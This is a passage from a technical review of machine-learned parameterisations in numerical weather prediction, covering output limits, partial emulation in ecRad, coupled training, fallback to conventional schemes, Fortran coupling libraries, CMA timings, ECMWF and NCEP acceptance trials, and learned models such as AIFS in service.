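The team also tried conserving water exactly in every cell by spreading any surplus or deficit over all the types of water. The model stayed stable, but its clouds formed at the wrong heights, and the team dropped the constraint. Real clouds do not conserve water within each cell, because rain and snow fall from one cell into the next. The classical scheme therefore conserves water only over a whole column.

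Limits also cannot make up for a poorly trained network. Networks trained on too little data exceeded the limits more often, and the simulation using the one trained on the fewest samples ran for only five days.

CMA applies simpler limits. For each output, the team chose a physically reasonable minimum and maximum, and the value that reaches the host model is

$$\hat{f} = \max\big(\min(f,\, f_{\max}),\, f_{\min}\big).$$

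The second referee of the paper by Jing and colleagues was right to doubt that clipping a flux to such a limit makes it correct. If the true flux is 420 watts per square metre, the network returns 900 and the limit is 500, the host model receives 500, which is still 80 watts per square metre too high.

Clipping a flux reduces its error if the true value lies within the limits, but it can increase the error in the heating rate computed from the clipped fluxes. Suppose the true upward fluxes at the two boundaries of a layer are 420 and 410 watts per square metre, and the network returns 520 and 510. Both are 100 too high, but their difference of 10 is correct. A limit of 500 reduces both to 500, so the difference becomes zero. In a layer that spans 10 hectopascals, this makes the heating rate wrong by more than 8 kelvin per day.

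Fixed limits also miss errors within the plausible range. If the network returned 300 watts per square metre of sunlight for a column at night, no global limit on sunlight would catch it. ICON's caps are tighter because they depend on the state of the cell.

Jing and colleagues do not report how often their limits acted. If the share matched ICON's upper figure of 0.1%, a forecast with 150 million radiation profiles would contain up to 150,000 clipped ones. CMA could largely remove the problem by calling RRTMG to compute the correct fluxes for each column with a clipped value. Recomputing 0.1% of the columns would take 0.1% of RRTMG's former computing time. CMA could also count these calls to answer the referee's question about how often the limits acted.

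### Replacing only part of the scheme

In its two main stages, a radiation scheme calculates how strongly the gases, clouds and aerosols in each layer absorb and scatter light, then solves the radiative transfer equations, which describe how energy flows between layers. In ECMWF's ecRad scheme, the networks described in *Implementation of a machine-learned gas optics parameterization* replace only the calculation of the gases' optical properties.

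This design removes several of the weaknesses above. The equations still produce the fluxes, so the heating rates are consistent with the fluxes. The network handles one layer at a time, so it works with any set of vertical levels without retraining. Its inputs do not include clouds, so the extreme clouds of a typhoon cannot take it outside its training data. Extreme cold still could, because temperature is one of its inputs.

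The networks are about as accurate as the original gas scheme, RRTMGP. Measured against a calculation that follows every absorption line, the typical error in clear-sky sunlight reaching the ground was 0.80 watts per square metre with the networks and 0.78 with RRTMGP. The networks also reproduced the effect of greenhouse gases at up to eight times the present amount of carbon dioxide. By comparison, when Song and Roh replaced an entire radiation scheme with networks, the typical shortwave flux error was roughly 15 watts per square metre relative to that scheme.

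The developers then ran ECMWF's model, coupled to an ocean model, for four separate years with each gas scheme. The climates produced with the networks and with RRTMGP differed less from each other than those produced with existing conventional schemes do. Differences in surface temperature, averaged around each circle of latitude, were not statistically significant. Four years contain 146 ten-day periods, and completing all of them without an interruption would still be compatible with an interruption rate of up to 2% per period. The case for this approach therefore depends more on how little the network controls than on the length of the runs.

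The main drawback is a smaller speed-up. The networks make gas optics almost three times faster and the whole radiation scheme 1.5 times faster, whereas CMA's emulator is six to eight times faster than RRTMG, depending on the number of processors.

How much this matters depends on the share of the host model's computing time spent on radiation. At ECMWF in 2017 that share was 5%, so making radiation 1.5 times faster would save about 2% of the total, and making it seven times faster would save about 4%. If the share were half, the savings would be 17% and 43%. Choosing the safer option therefore sacrifices little speed at a centre like ECMWF, but much more at a centre with a slow radiation scheme.

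### Training while coupled

An offline-trained network never sees the consequences of its own mistakes. In 2020 Rasp proposed a second stage of training to change this, for networks that learn from a detailed simulation. The coarse model runs with the network inside it, and the detailed model runs alongside. A weak pull, called nudging, keeps the detailed model close to the state that the hybrid model has reached. The network's target at each step is

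$$y = \Delta_{\text{detailed}} - \Delta_{\text{coarse}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{detailed}}$ is the detailed model's own change over the step, without the nudging, and $\Delta_{\text{coarse}}$ is the change in the coarse model from everything except the network. If the network starts a runaway feedback, the detailed model does not follow it. The error becomes large, and the next update corrects the network.

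Rasp tested the method on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that mimics some features of the atmosphere, with 36 slow variables that each interact with ten fast ones. A network first trained on a version with the wrong settings gradually learned the right relation. But networks trained offline are already stable in Lorenz 96, so the experiment could show that the training works but not that it prevents crashes.

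Nudging that is too strong may make a realistic detailed model respond unrealistically or blow up, while nudging that is too weak lets the two models drift apart and makes the targets meaningless. The method also takes a lot of computing because the detailed model has to run throughout the training. Rasp left open what to do when the hybrid model crashes despite the nudging.

Emulators avoid most of these difficulties. A radiation network's reference, RRTMG, can process the same columns that the hybrid model produces, so the method needs no second atmosphere and no nudging. During training runs, the hybrid model could call RRTMG alongside the network, which would learn from the differences between their outputs. CMA's retraining applies the same idea more slowly. The team runs the forecasts, collects the problem cases and then trains the network again.

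Another method is to train the network on several time steps at once, which penalises errors that grow from one step to the next. Rasp describes an early version in which Brenowitz and Bretherton trained their network on sequences of steps in a single column. They also removed the upper-level inputs, and the simulation was stable but drifted. A single column contains no gravity waves, so single-column training cannot penalise errors that grow through them.

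NeuralGCM, the hybrid model whose weights Pantiukhin and colleagues edited, goes further by training the network together with the dynamical core, on global forecasts of up to a few days. This requires derivatives of the whole host model, which most operational codes do not provide in full. It also did not guarantee long-run stability. The 1.4-degree version broke down after about four months, far beyond the length of the forecasts it was trained on. That may be stable enough for a centre that only needs forecasts of ten or 15 days.

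### Handing difficult columns to the original scheme

If the original scheme stays in the program, the model can call it whenever the emulator is unreliable. Krasnopolsky and colleagues proposed this arrangement, called a compound parameterisation, in 2008. Jing and colleagues describe two versions for radiation that Song and colleagues developed in 2021. One uses an additional network to predict the emulator's heating errors from its inputs. The other estimates the uncertainty from the cloud fraction alone. Both substantially reduced the hybrid model's forecast errors.

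How much speed survives depends on how many columns the original scheme receives. If the network is $k$ times faster and a share $s$ of the columns goes to the original scheme, the radiation calculation takes a fraction $1/k + s$ of its former time, plus the time for the detector. With $k = 7$ and a negligible detector, the speed-ups are:

| Share of columns sent to the original scheme | Remaining speed-up |
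| --- | --- |
| None | 7.0 |
| 1% | 6.5 |
| 10% | 4.1 |
| 40% | 1.8 |
| 70% | 1.2 |

Sanford and colleagues' detectors prevented a crash, but they flagged 40 to 70% of the globe in the runs with wind corrections, so a radiation emulator with such a detector would hardly be worth installing.

*Beyond the Training Data* replaces the all-or-nothing choice with a gradual one. The convection network has a second set of outputs that predict its own error. The team ranks each predicted error against those on its validation data, which gives a percentile $q$ from 0 (most confident) to 100. The network's weight is then

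$$\lambda = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for } q \le p_0, \\ (p_1 - q)/(p_1 - p_0) & \text{for } p_0 < q < p_1, \\ 0 & \text{for } q \ge p_1, \end{cases}$$

and the model uses $\lambda$ times the network's output plus $1-\lambda$ times the output of the conventional Tiedtke convection scheme. With $p_0 = 10$ and $p_1 = 60$, the network works alone in its most confident 10% of cases, the Tiedtke scheme works alone in the least confident 40%, and the model blends the two in between.

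The network's average weight in ICON was about 0.67, compared with the 0.35 expected if the inputs had been like the validation data. The network was therefore more confident in a host model it had never seen than on data from the model it was trained on. The team suspects overconfidence, because the error estimate comes from the same network as the tendencies and can extrapolate just as badly, although some of the ICON cases may have been easier.

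The predicted error is also an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity because it grows with the size of the tendencies. As a result, the network had the least confidence in ordinary moist tropical columns and almost complete confidence near the poles, where convection is weak. The team acknowledges that a detector trained to recognise unfamiliar columns, like those of Sanford and colleagues, may be more reliable for preventing crashes. Confidence-based mixing is easier to build because it needs no separate detector.

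Mixing mainly improved accuracy, and that gain shrank in the longer test. The team chose the 10–60 setting because it had the smallest rainfall error of the mixtures they tried over one simulated year. Its typical error in rainfall by latitude was 0.387 millimetres per day, compared with 0.491 for the Tiedtke scheme and 0.600 for a network alone. Over 20 years, with networks retrained with noise, the errors were 0.380 for the mixture, 0.382 for the Tiedtke scheme and 0.459 for the network alone, leaving the mixture with almost no advantage over the conventional scheme. The network alone also finished the 20 years, so mixing was not necessary for stability once the training included noise.

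This version also saves no computing time, because ICON runs both convection schemes in every column. The whole model takes about twice as long as with the Tiedtke scheme. To save time, a radiation emulator would have to call RRTMG only where the detector requires it.

Even then, the calls would be unevenly distributed. In a typhoon, hundreds of neighbouring columns may need RRTMG at once, and all the other processors would have to wait for the few that handle that region. CMA already redistributes shortwave calculations between processors, because the sun lights only half the globe at a time. It could do the same with the flagged columns, though this would require some extra communication.

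## Operational centres: installation, acceptance trials and systems in service

Developers usually train neural networks in Python, with libraries such as PyTorch, but most operational forecast models are Fortran programs. A Fortran program cannot call a Python network directly, so a centre has to connect the two. The method affects how long each call takes and how much work each retraining requires.

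### From Python to Fortran

The simplest method is to write the network's arithmetic into the Fortran code, with the weights as constants. This adds no overhead to the call, but developers must edit the forecast model every time they retrain the network. The Fortran-Keras Bridge, which Ott and colleagues used to couple their 108 networks, reads the weights from a text file instead, so developers can change networks without recompiling. According to Jing and colleagues, it mainly supports fully connected layers, so a centre that wanted a transformer would have to program the missing parts in Fortran.

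Another method leaves the network in Python and runs it as a separate program beside the forecast model. As Xiao and colleagues describe it, the forecast model collects its columns, converts the data to the format the network's program uses, sends them and waits for the result, while a controller synchronises the two programs. Any Python network can be used without translation, which helps with early debugging and with training a network while it is coupled to the forecast model. But the exchange delays every call, which matters most for a scheme that runs at every time step.

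CMA uses a small compiled library called TorchNWP, built on LibTorch, the C++ version of PyTorch, which runs without Python. The developer saves the trained network's structure and weights in one file. TorchNWP loads this file at the start of the forecast, runs the network whenever the Fortran code calls it, and frees the memory at the end. Everything runs inside one program, so the forecast does not have to wait to exchange data with a separate one, and a retrained network of the same shape only needs a new file. The E3SM Project's *FTorch* connects Fortran programs to PyTorch networks in much the same way. *ClimSim-Online* (2023) describes the coupling software for a version of E3SM with embedded cloud models. This software uses a library that can also start a Python interpreter for networks from other toolkits, but its developers use the compiled route for speed.

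Compiled libraries are still awkward to maintain. Fortran stores a table column by column and C++ row by row. If the connecting code mishandles this difference, the network receives scrambled profiles, possibly without any error message. TorchNWP handles the reordering itself and keeps the scaling of inputs and outputs inside the network file, so nobody has to repeat the scaling in Fortran. Jing and colleagues concede that mixing languages makes debugging and stability testing harder. The coupling software can also stop a run by itself, as when a memory fault ended ten of the runs with the Kaggle designs.

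ECMWF is developing Infero, a more general library by Bonanni, Hawkes and Quintino. Fortran, C, C++ and Python programs can call it, and it can pass the network to several engines, so ECMWF could change engines without rewriting the forecast model. Its developers warn in the documentation that it is "not yet ready for operational use".

Trained networks also fit poorly into rules that centres wrote for ordinary code. Under NCEP's *Environmental Equivalence 2 (EE2) Consolidated Document* (2018), the operations staff must be able to rebuild every program from its source code with a single command. Binary files, which would include a trained network, are delivered separately. Rebuilding CMA's shortwave network would mean repeating its 68 hours of training, and the new weights would probably not be exactly the same. To be able to correct a fault years later, a centre therefore has to archive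 the training data and settings as well as the network.

### CMA's timings

Jing and colleagues timed the radiation emulator and RRTMG on ordinary processors, with the same number of columns on each core.

| Processor cores | RRTMG (seconds) | Emulator (seconds) | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,920 | 1.441 | 0.204 | 7.1 |
| 3,840 | 0.715 | 0.093 | 7.7 |
| 7,680 | 0.342 | 0.053 | 6.5 |
| 11,520 | 0.228 | 0.037 | 6.2 |
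| 15,360 | 0.177 | 0.028 | 6.3 |

They describe this as nearly eightfold on average. The average of the five ratios is 6.7, and none of them reaches eight.

The speed-up applies only to the radiation calculation. Jing and colleagues do not give the running time of the whole model or say exactly what one timing covers. If it covers one hourly call, then on 15,360 cores the emulator cuts the time spent on radiation in a ten-day forecast from about 42 seconds with RRTMG to about 7, a saving of about 36 seconds. On 1,920 cores it would save about five minutes, but the rest of the forecast also takes much longer.

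RRTMG is also a fairly slow scheme to compare with. The conventional method that Hill and colleagues describe is about five times faster for the longwave, and much of the emulator's advantage would disappear against a scheme like that.

Small networks can lose their speed advantage on large machines. CMA's emulator of gravity-wave drag was twice as fast as the original scheme on fewer than 8,000 cores, but beyond that, adding cores slowed it down. This is probably because each core then has few columns to process, so the fixed time for calling the library becomes a large part of the total. Xiao and colleagues propose moving the network to graphics processors. That would speed up the network, but the model would also spend time moving data to and from them, as Jing and colleagues note for radiation.

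### When the host model changes

The CMA radiation network needed no change to move from the 25 km grid of its training data to the 12.5 km forecast model, because it processes one column at a time and both versions of the model have the same levels. Changing the levels would cause problems, because the network takes 89 values per variable and its fully connected layers have separate weights for each position in the column. With more levels, the arrays would not fit and the error would be obvious. If a centre moved the levels but kept their number, the program would still run, but the network would apply what it had learned about one height to another.

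Centres routinely change their vertical grids. NCEP's *GFS.v16 Implementation* (2020) lists 127 levels and a higher model top among the features of the new version. A centre may also use several vertical grids at once. In 2018 ECMWF ran its single high-resolution forecast with 137 levels and its ensemble with 91, so a whole-column network would have needed two versions. Networks that work on one cell or one layer, such as the ICON microphysics network and the gas networks in ecRad, avoid this problem.

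A network can also become outdated without any change to the grid. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) describes the version of ECMWF's model that has been in use since May 2026, according to ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide*. This version keeps the same horizontal and vertical resolution but revises the scheme for drag from gravity waves that are not caused by mountains. Chantry and colleagues emulated an earlier version of this scheme in 2021. Together with weaker vertical mixing, the revision improved forecasts of the quasi-biennial oscillation by up to 15%. An emulator trained on the old scheme would have kept reproducing the old drag, so ECMWF would have missed part of this gain until it retrained the network.

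The same upgrade changed the aerosol amounts that the radiation scheme receives. A radiation emulator that takes aerosols as an input might remain accurate if the new amounts are within the range of its training data. Someone would still have to check this, and might have to check again after later upgrades, which ECMWF releases once or twice a year.

### Derivatives for data assimilation

Each forecast needs a starting state, and many centres compute it with a method called four-dimensional variational data assimilation, or 4D-Var. The program runs a short forecast, compares it with the observations made during that period (12 hours in ECMWF's main analysis), and adjusts the starting state until the fit is as good as possible. To know which way to adjust, it needs the derivatives of the forecast model, including those of the physics schemes. For a network with Jacobian $J$, the two operations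 are

$$\Delta y = J\,\Delta x, \qquad x^{*} = J^{\mathsf T} y^{*}.$$

The tangent linear model (left) gives the change in the output caused by a small change in the input. The adjoint model (right) converts a sensitivity to the output, $y^{*}$, into a sensitivity to the input, $x^{*}$.

Programmers have traditionally written such code by hand, which is slow and prone to error. For networks, the software that computes gradients during training can do the work. TorchNWP multiplies the network's output by $y^{*}$ and adds up the products to get a single number,

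$$k = y \cdot y^{*},$$

and then differentiates $k$ with respect to the input, which gives $J^{\mathsf T} y^{*}$. The same code works for any network design, so a retrained network brings its own derivatives with it. This is a real advantage over conventional schemes, whose derivative code has to follow every change to the physics.

The derivatives are exact for the network, but they may differ from those of the scheme it copies. Emulator A, in the two-quantity example of the theory section, had an $R^2$ of 0.9999 and a derivative of the wrong sign. In 4D-Var, a network like that would push one part of the starting state in the wrong direction. Xiao and colleagues recommend checking the network's adjoint against a conventional one, but publish no results from that check and no forecasts started from analyses that used their derivatives. Chantry and Dueben reported successful assimilation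 experiments at ECMWF, which are better evidence but covered only gravity-wave drag.

A centre can also use the network in the forecast and keep the original scheme's derivatives in the assimilation. It then has to maintain both, and the assimilation works with slightly different physics from the forecast. Assimilation methods that use an ensemble of forecasts to estimate how the physics responds to small changes need no derivative code, but the network still runs in the short forecasts they use.

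### How a new model version is accepted

A learned parameterisation would enter service as one change among many in a new model version. Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues (2018), in *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS*, describe a process of 9 to 12 months that ends with these stages:

| Stage | What ECMWF runs | Usual length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate changes | Each change on a coarser grid, for the latest summer and winter, against a control | 2 months |
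| Merged changes | The same tests on successive combined versions | 2 months |
| Full resolution | Forecast, ensemble and assimilation on the operational grids | 2 months |
| Parallel running | The new version beside the operational one, with minor fixes allowed | 2 months |
| Release candidate | A frozen version in or near real time, with all its data open to users | 1 month, or 3 for a change of resolution |

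Any change that unexpectedly increases computing time must be justified, so an emulator's speed counts somewhat in its favour. ECMWF can accept a new version that does not improve every score if it makes forecasts better, represents the Earth more realistically or adds useful products. Cycle 50r1 improved most scores but increased errors in the height of the 50-hectopascal surface by up to 15% and in tropical 2-metre temperature by 1 to 2%. By that standard, slightly worse wind scores would not rule out CMA's hybrid model if the time it saves were valuable enough.

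ECMWF designed these trials to measure accuracy, but they would also test stability. For the merged versions, ECMWF runs 21-member ensembles every eight days for a year, or about 960 forecasts of 15 days. If all of them finished, the interruption rate would be below 0.3% assuming the members were independent, or below about 6% assuming all members of an ensemble failed together. For Cycle 50r1, the published scores come from over 420 single forecasts and 117 ensembles of 50 members, spread over more than a year. Polichtchouk and colleagues do not report whether any run stopped early. For a version with a learned parameterisation, the number of runs that stopped early would be worth publishing with the scores.

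NCEP's trial of GFS version 16 took ten months. Developers froze the code on 19 May 2020, and forecasters around the country evaluated it from 3 August to 25 September. NCEP's *GFSv16 Official Evaluation* gives 9 October as the date of the handover to the operations staff, who tested the new version for 30 days from February 2021 and put it into service on 22 March. Before the handover, forecasters had scored it against the old version on a scale from −3 to +3. For 2-metre temperature in the short range, 95% of the ratings were zero or better. NCEP (2020) counted a zero as a success, because matching the old version was acceptable. An emulator would need the same kind of criterion, since its purpose is to match the old scheme.

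The dates of this trial also show why the parallel run should continue until the day of the switch. NCEP (2020) records the retrospective and real-time runs as complete on 31 August. The first of the six forecasts that crashed on Typhoon Haishen started on 2 September. If the developers had switched off the new version when they met their milestone, they would have missed most of the evidence for a fault in the dynamical core.

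CMA has published less evidence than either of these trials provides. Its scores cover two months, and its four-month real-time run started one forecast a day, while its operational model runs four times a day. Jing and colleagues report no ensemble forecasts or assimilation with the network.

### Delivery targets and a way back

NCEP (2011) reports that its operations centre had regularly met a target of producing 99% of products within 15 minutes of the expected time. NCEP (2022) still gives an on-time rate above 99%. The remaining 1% must cover all delays, including those caused by broken hardware, missing data and human error. At four forecasts a day, 1% is about 15 forecasts a year. The results of CMA's real-time run do not rule out an interruption rate of 2.5%, or about 37 forecasts a year.

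A forecast can still be on time after an interruption if the model resumes quickly. NCEP requires every job longer than 15 minutes to save its state at intervals and to continue from the last saved state when someone restarts it. This works well after a hardware failure, but if a neural network caused the crash, the restarted model would normally repeat the same calculations and crash again unless it switched to the original scheme.

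Switching from the network back to the original radiation scheme after a crash would probably add little time to a forecast. ECMWF's ten-day forecast took 65 minutes in 2018, or just over three minutes for each 12 hours of weather. If the model saved its state every 12 hours, a crash would waste about three minutes of computing at most, and the remaining days would run somewhat more slowly with the original scheme. The centre would have to keep that scheme compiled into the program and up to date, and test it from states that the network had produced.

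Some remedies for crashes fit poorly with operational rules. NCEP wants programs to stop as soon as they detect a serious error, so that bad values do not spread, and requires a logged warning when a job falls back on backup data. A limit that silently replaces an implausible flux would violate the spirit of both rules. NCEP's operations staff also check that a new version has no unannounced changes in timing or computer use. A hybrid model that sends unfamiliar columns to the original scheme takes longer on days with more extreme weather, so the developers would have to state its longest running time as well as its average.

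The centre also needs a fallback for the whole computer. In 2018 ECMWF had two identical clusters and chose its resolution so that either one could finish all time-critical work on schedule. During the busiest hour, that work filled about 85% of a cluster's usable nodes. ECMWF (2026) says that one reason it operates its own machines is to have capacity for urgent reruns. If a network could meet its deadline only on graphics processors, any backup cluster would need them as well.

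### What is in service

As of late 2026, no document from ECMWF, NCEP or CMA appears to describe a learned parameterisation in official service. CMA is closest. Its radiation network has run in real time every day inside the national forecast model, but Jing and colleagues compare it with "the operational system", which still uses RRTMG. Xiao and colleagues say their gravity-wave network meets operational requirements, based on scores after six hours and a stable ten-day run, but they do not report that it is in service.

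Polichtchouk and colleagues list no learned parameterisation among the changes in ECMWF's Cycle 50r1. ECMWF does have a programme for combining machine learning with the IFS, and reported in 2025 that elements of it were already in the operational pipeline. Its examples, none of which replaces a physics scheme, are learned properties of sea ice, corrections for model bias in the assimilation, and a weak pull of the IFS towards a learned model's large-scale weather.

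In a related project, *Development of an offline and online hybrid model*, Chrust, Farchi and colleagues (2025) add a network to the IFS that predicts the model's errors from the current weather. After training the network offline, they let 4D-Var adjust its weights along with the starting state, so that it keeps learning from observations. They presented this as work in progress.

| System | What the network computes | Status |
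| --- | --- | --- |
| CMA model with radiation network | Radiation | Daily real-time trial |
| CMA model with gravity-wave network | Gravity-wave drag | Coupled tests |
| IFS with gravity-wave network | Gravity-wave drag | Research forecasts, 2021 |
| IFS with error-correction network | Correction to the model's errors | In development, 2025 |
| ECMWF's AIFS | The whole forecast | Official service since February 2025 |
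| NOAA's AIGFS and AIGEFS | The whole forecast | Official service since December 2025 |

Operational centres are willing to put neural networks into service. ECMWF was running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) in real time by October 2023 and made it operational on 25 February 2025. An ensemble version followed in July 2025. ECMWF now upgrades the AIFS through the same procedures as its physics-based model, the IFS, and gives users documentation and test data before each change.

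### Fully learned models as the alternative

Emulators were developed mainly to save computing time, but fully learned models save far more of it. *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (insideHPC) reports that a 16-day forecast with the AIGFS uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the GFS and finishes in about 40 minutes. An emulator cannot save nearly as much. Even if radiation took half of a model's computing time and a network reduced that to zero, the other half would remain. Fully learned models are also more accurate on most large-scale measures, whereas an emulator at best matches the scheme it copies.

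The physics-based model is still needed, however, because the AIFS starts from analysis fields produced by data assimilation with the IFS. In 2018, ECMWF's 25 parallel assimilations used about 4,600 node-hours a day, not much less than the 5,300 for its 51-member ensemble forecast. A learned model could take over the ensemble forecast without changing the assimilation. A fast, reliable emulator would therefore be most useful in the assimilation, where it may need good derivatives as well as good outputs.

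Even in the assimilation, emulators have strong competition from ordinary software engineering. In Cycle 50r1, ECMWF ran the forecasts inside the assimilation at lower numerical precision and used a coarser grid for the first round of adjustments in the parallel assimilations. According to Polichtchouk and colleagues, these changes together cut the computation by about 40% without degrading the error estimates. By comparison, radiation took only about 5% of the forecast model's computation in 2017.

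Physics-based models also predict tropical cyclone intensity better. ECMWF reports that the first AIFS improved cyclone tracks but significantly underestimated intensity, and NOAA found the same pattern in the AIGFS. This is a good reason to keep a detailed physics-based model running, but a weaker one for putting a radiation emulator into it, because typhoons are among the conditions that stopped CMA's first network.

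NOAA's ensembles give a different reason to reduce the computing that model physics needs. The learned ensemble, AIGEFS, has 31 members and uses 9% of the computing resources of the physics-based ensemble, with comparable skill. NOAA combined it with 31 physics-based members to form HGEFS, which consistently beat both of its halves on most measures. The physics-based half uses more than 90% of the computing, so a modest saving there would free more computing than any further saving in the learned half.
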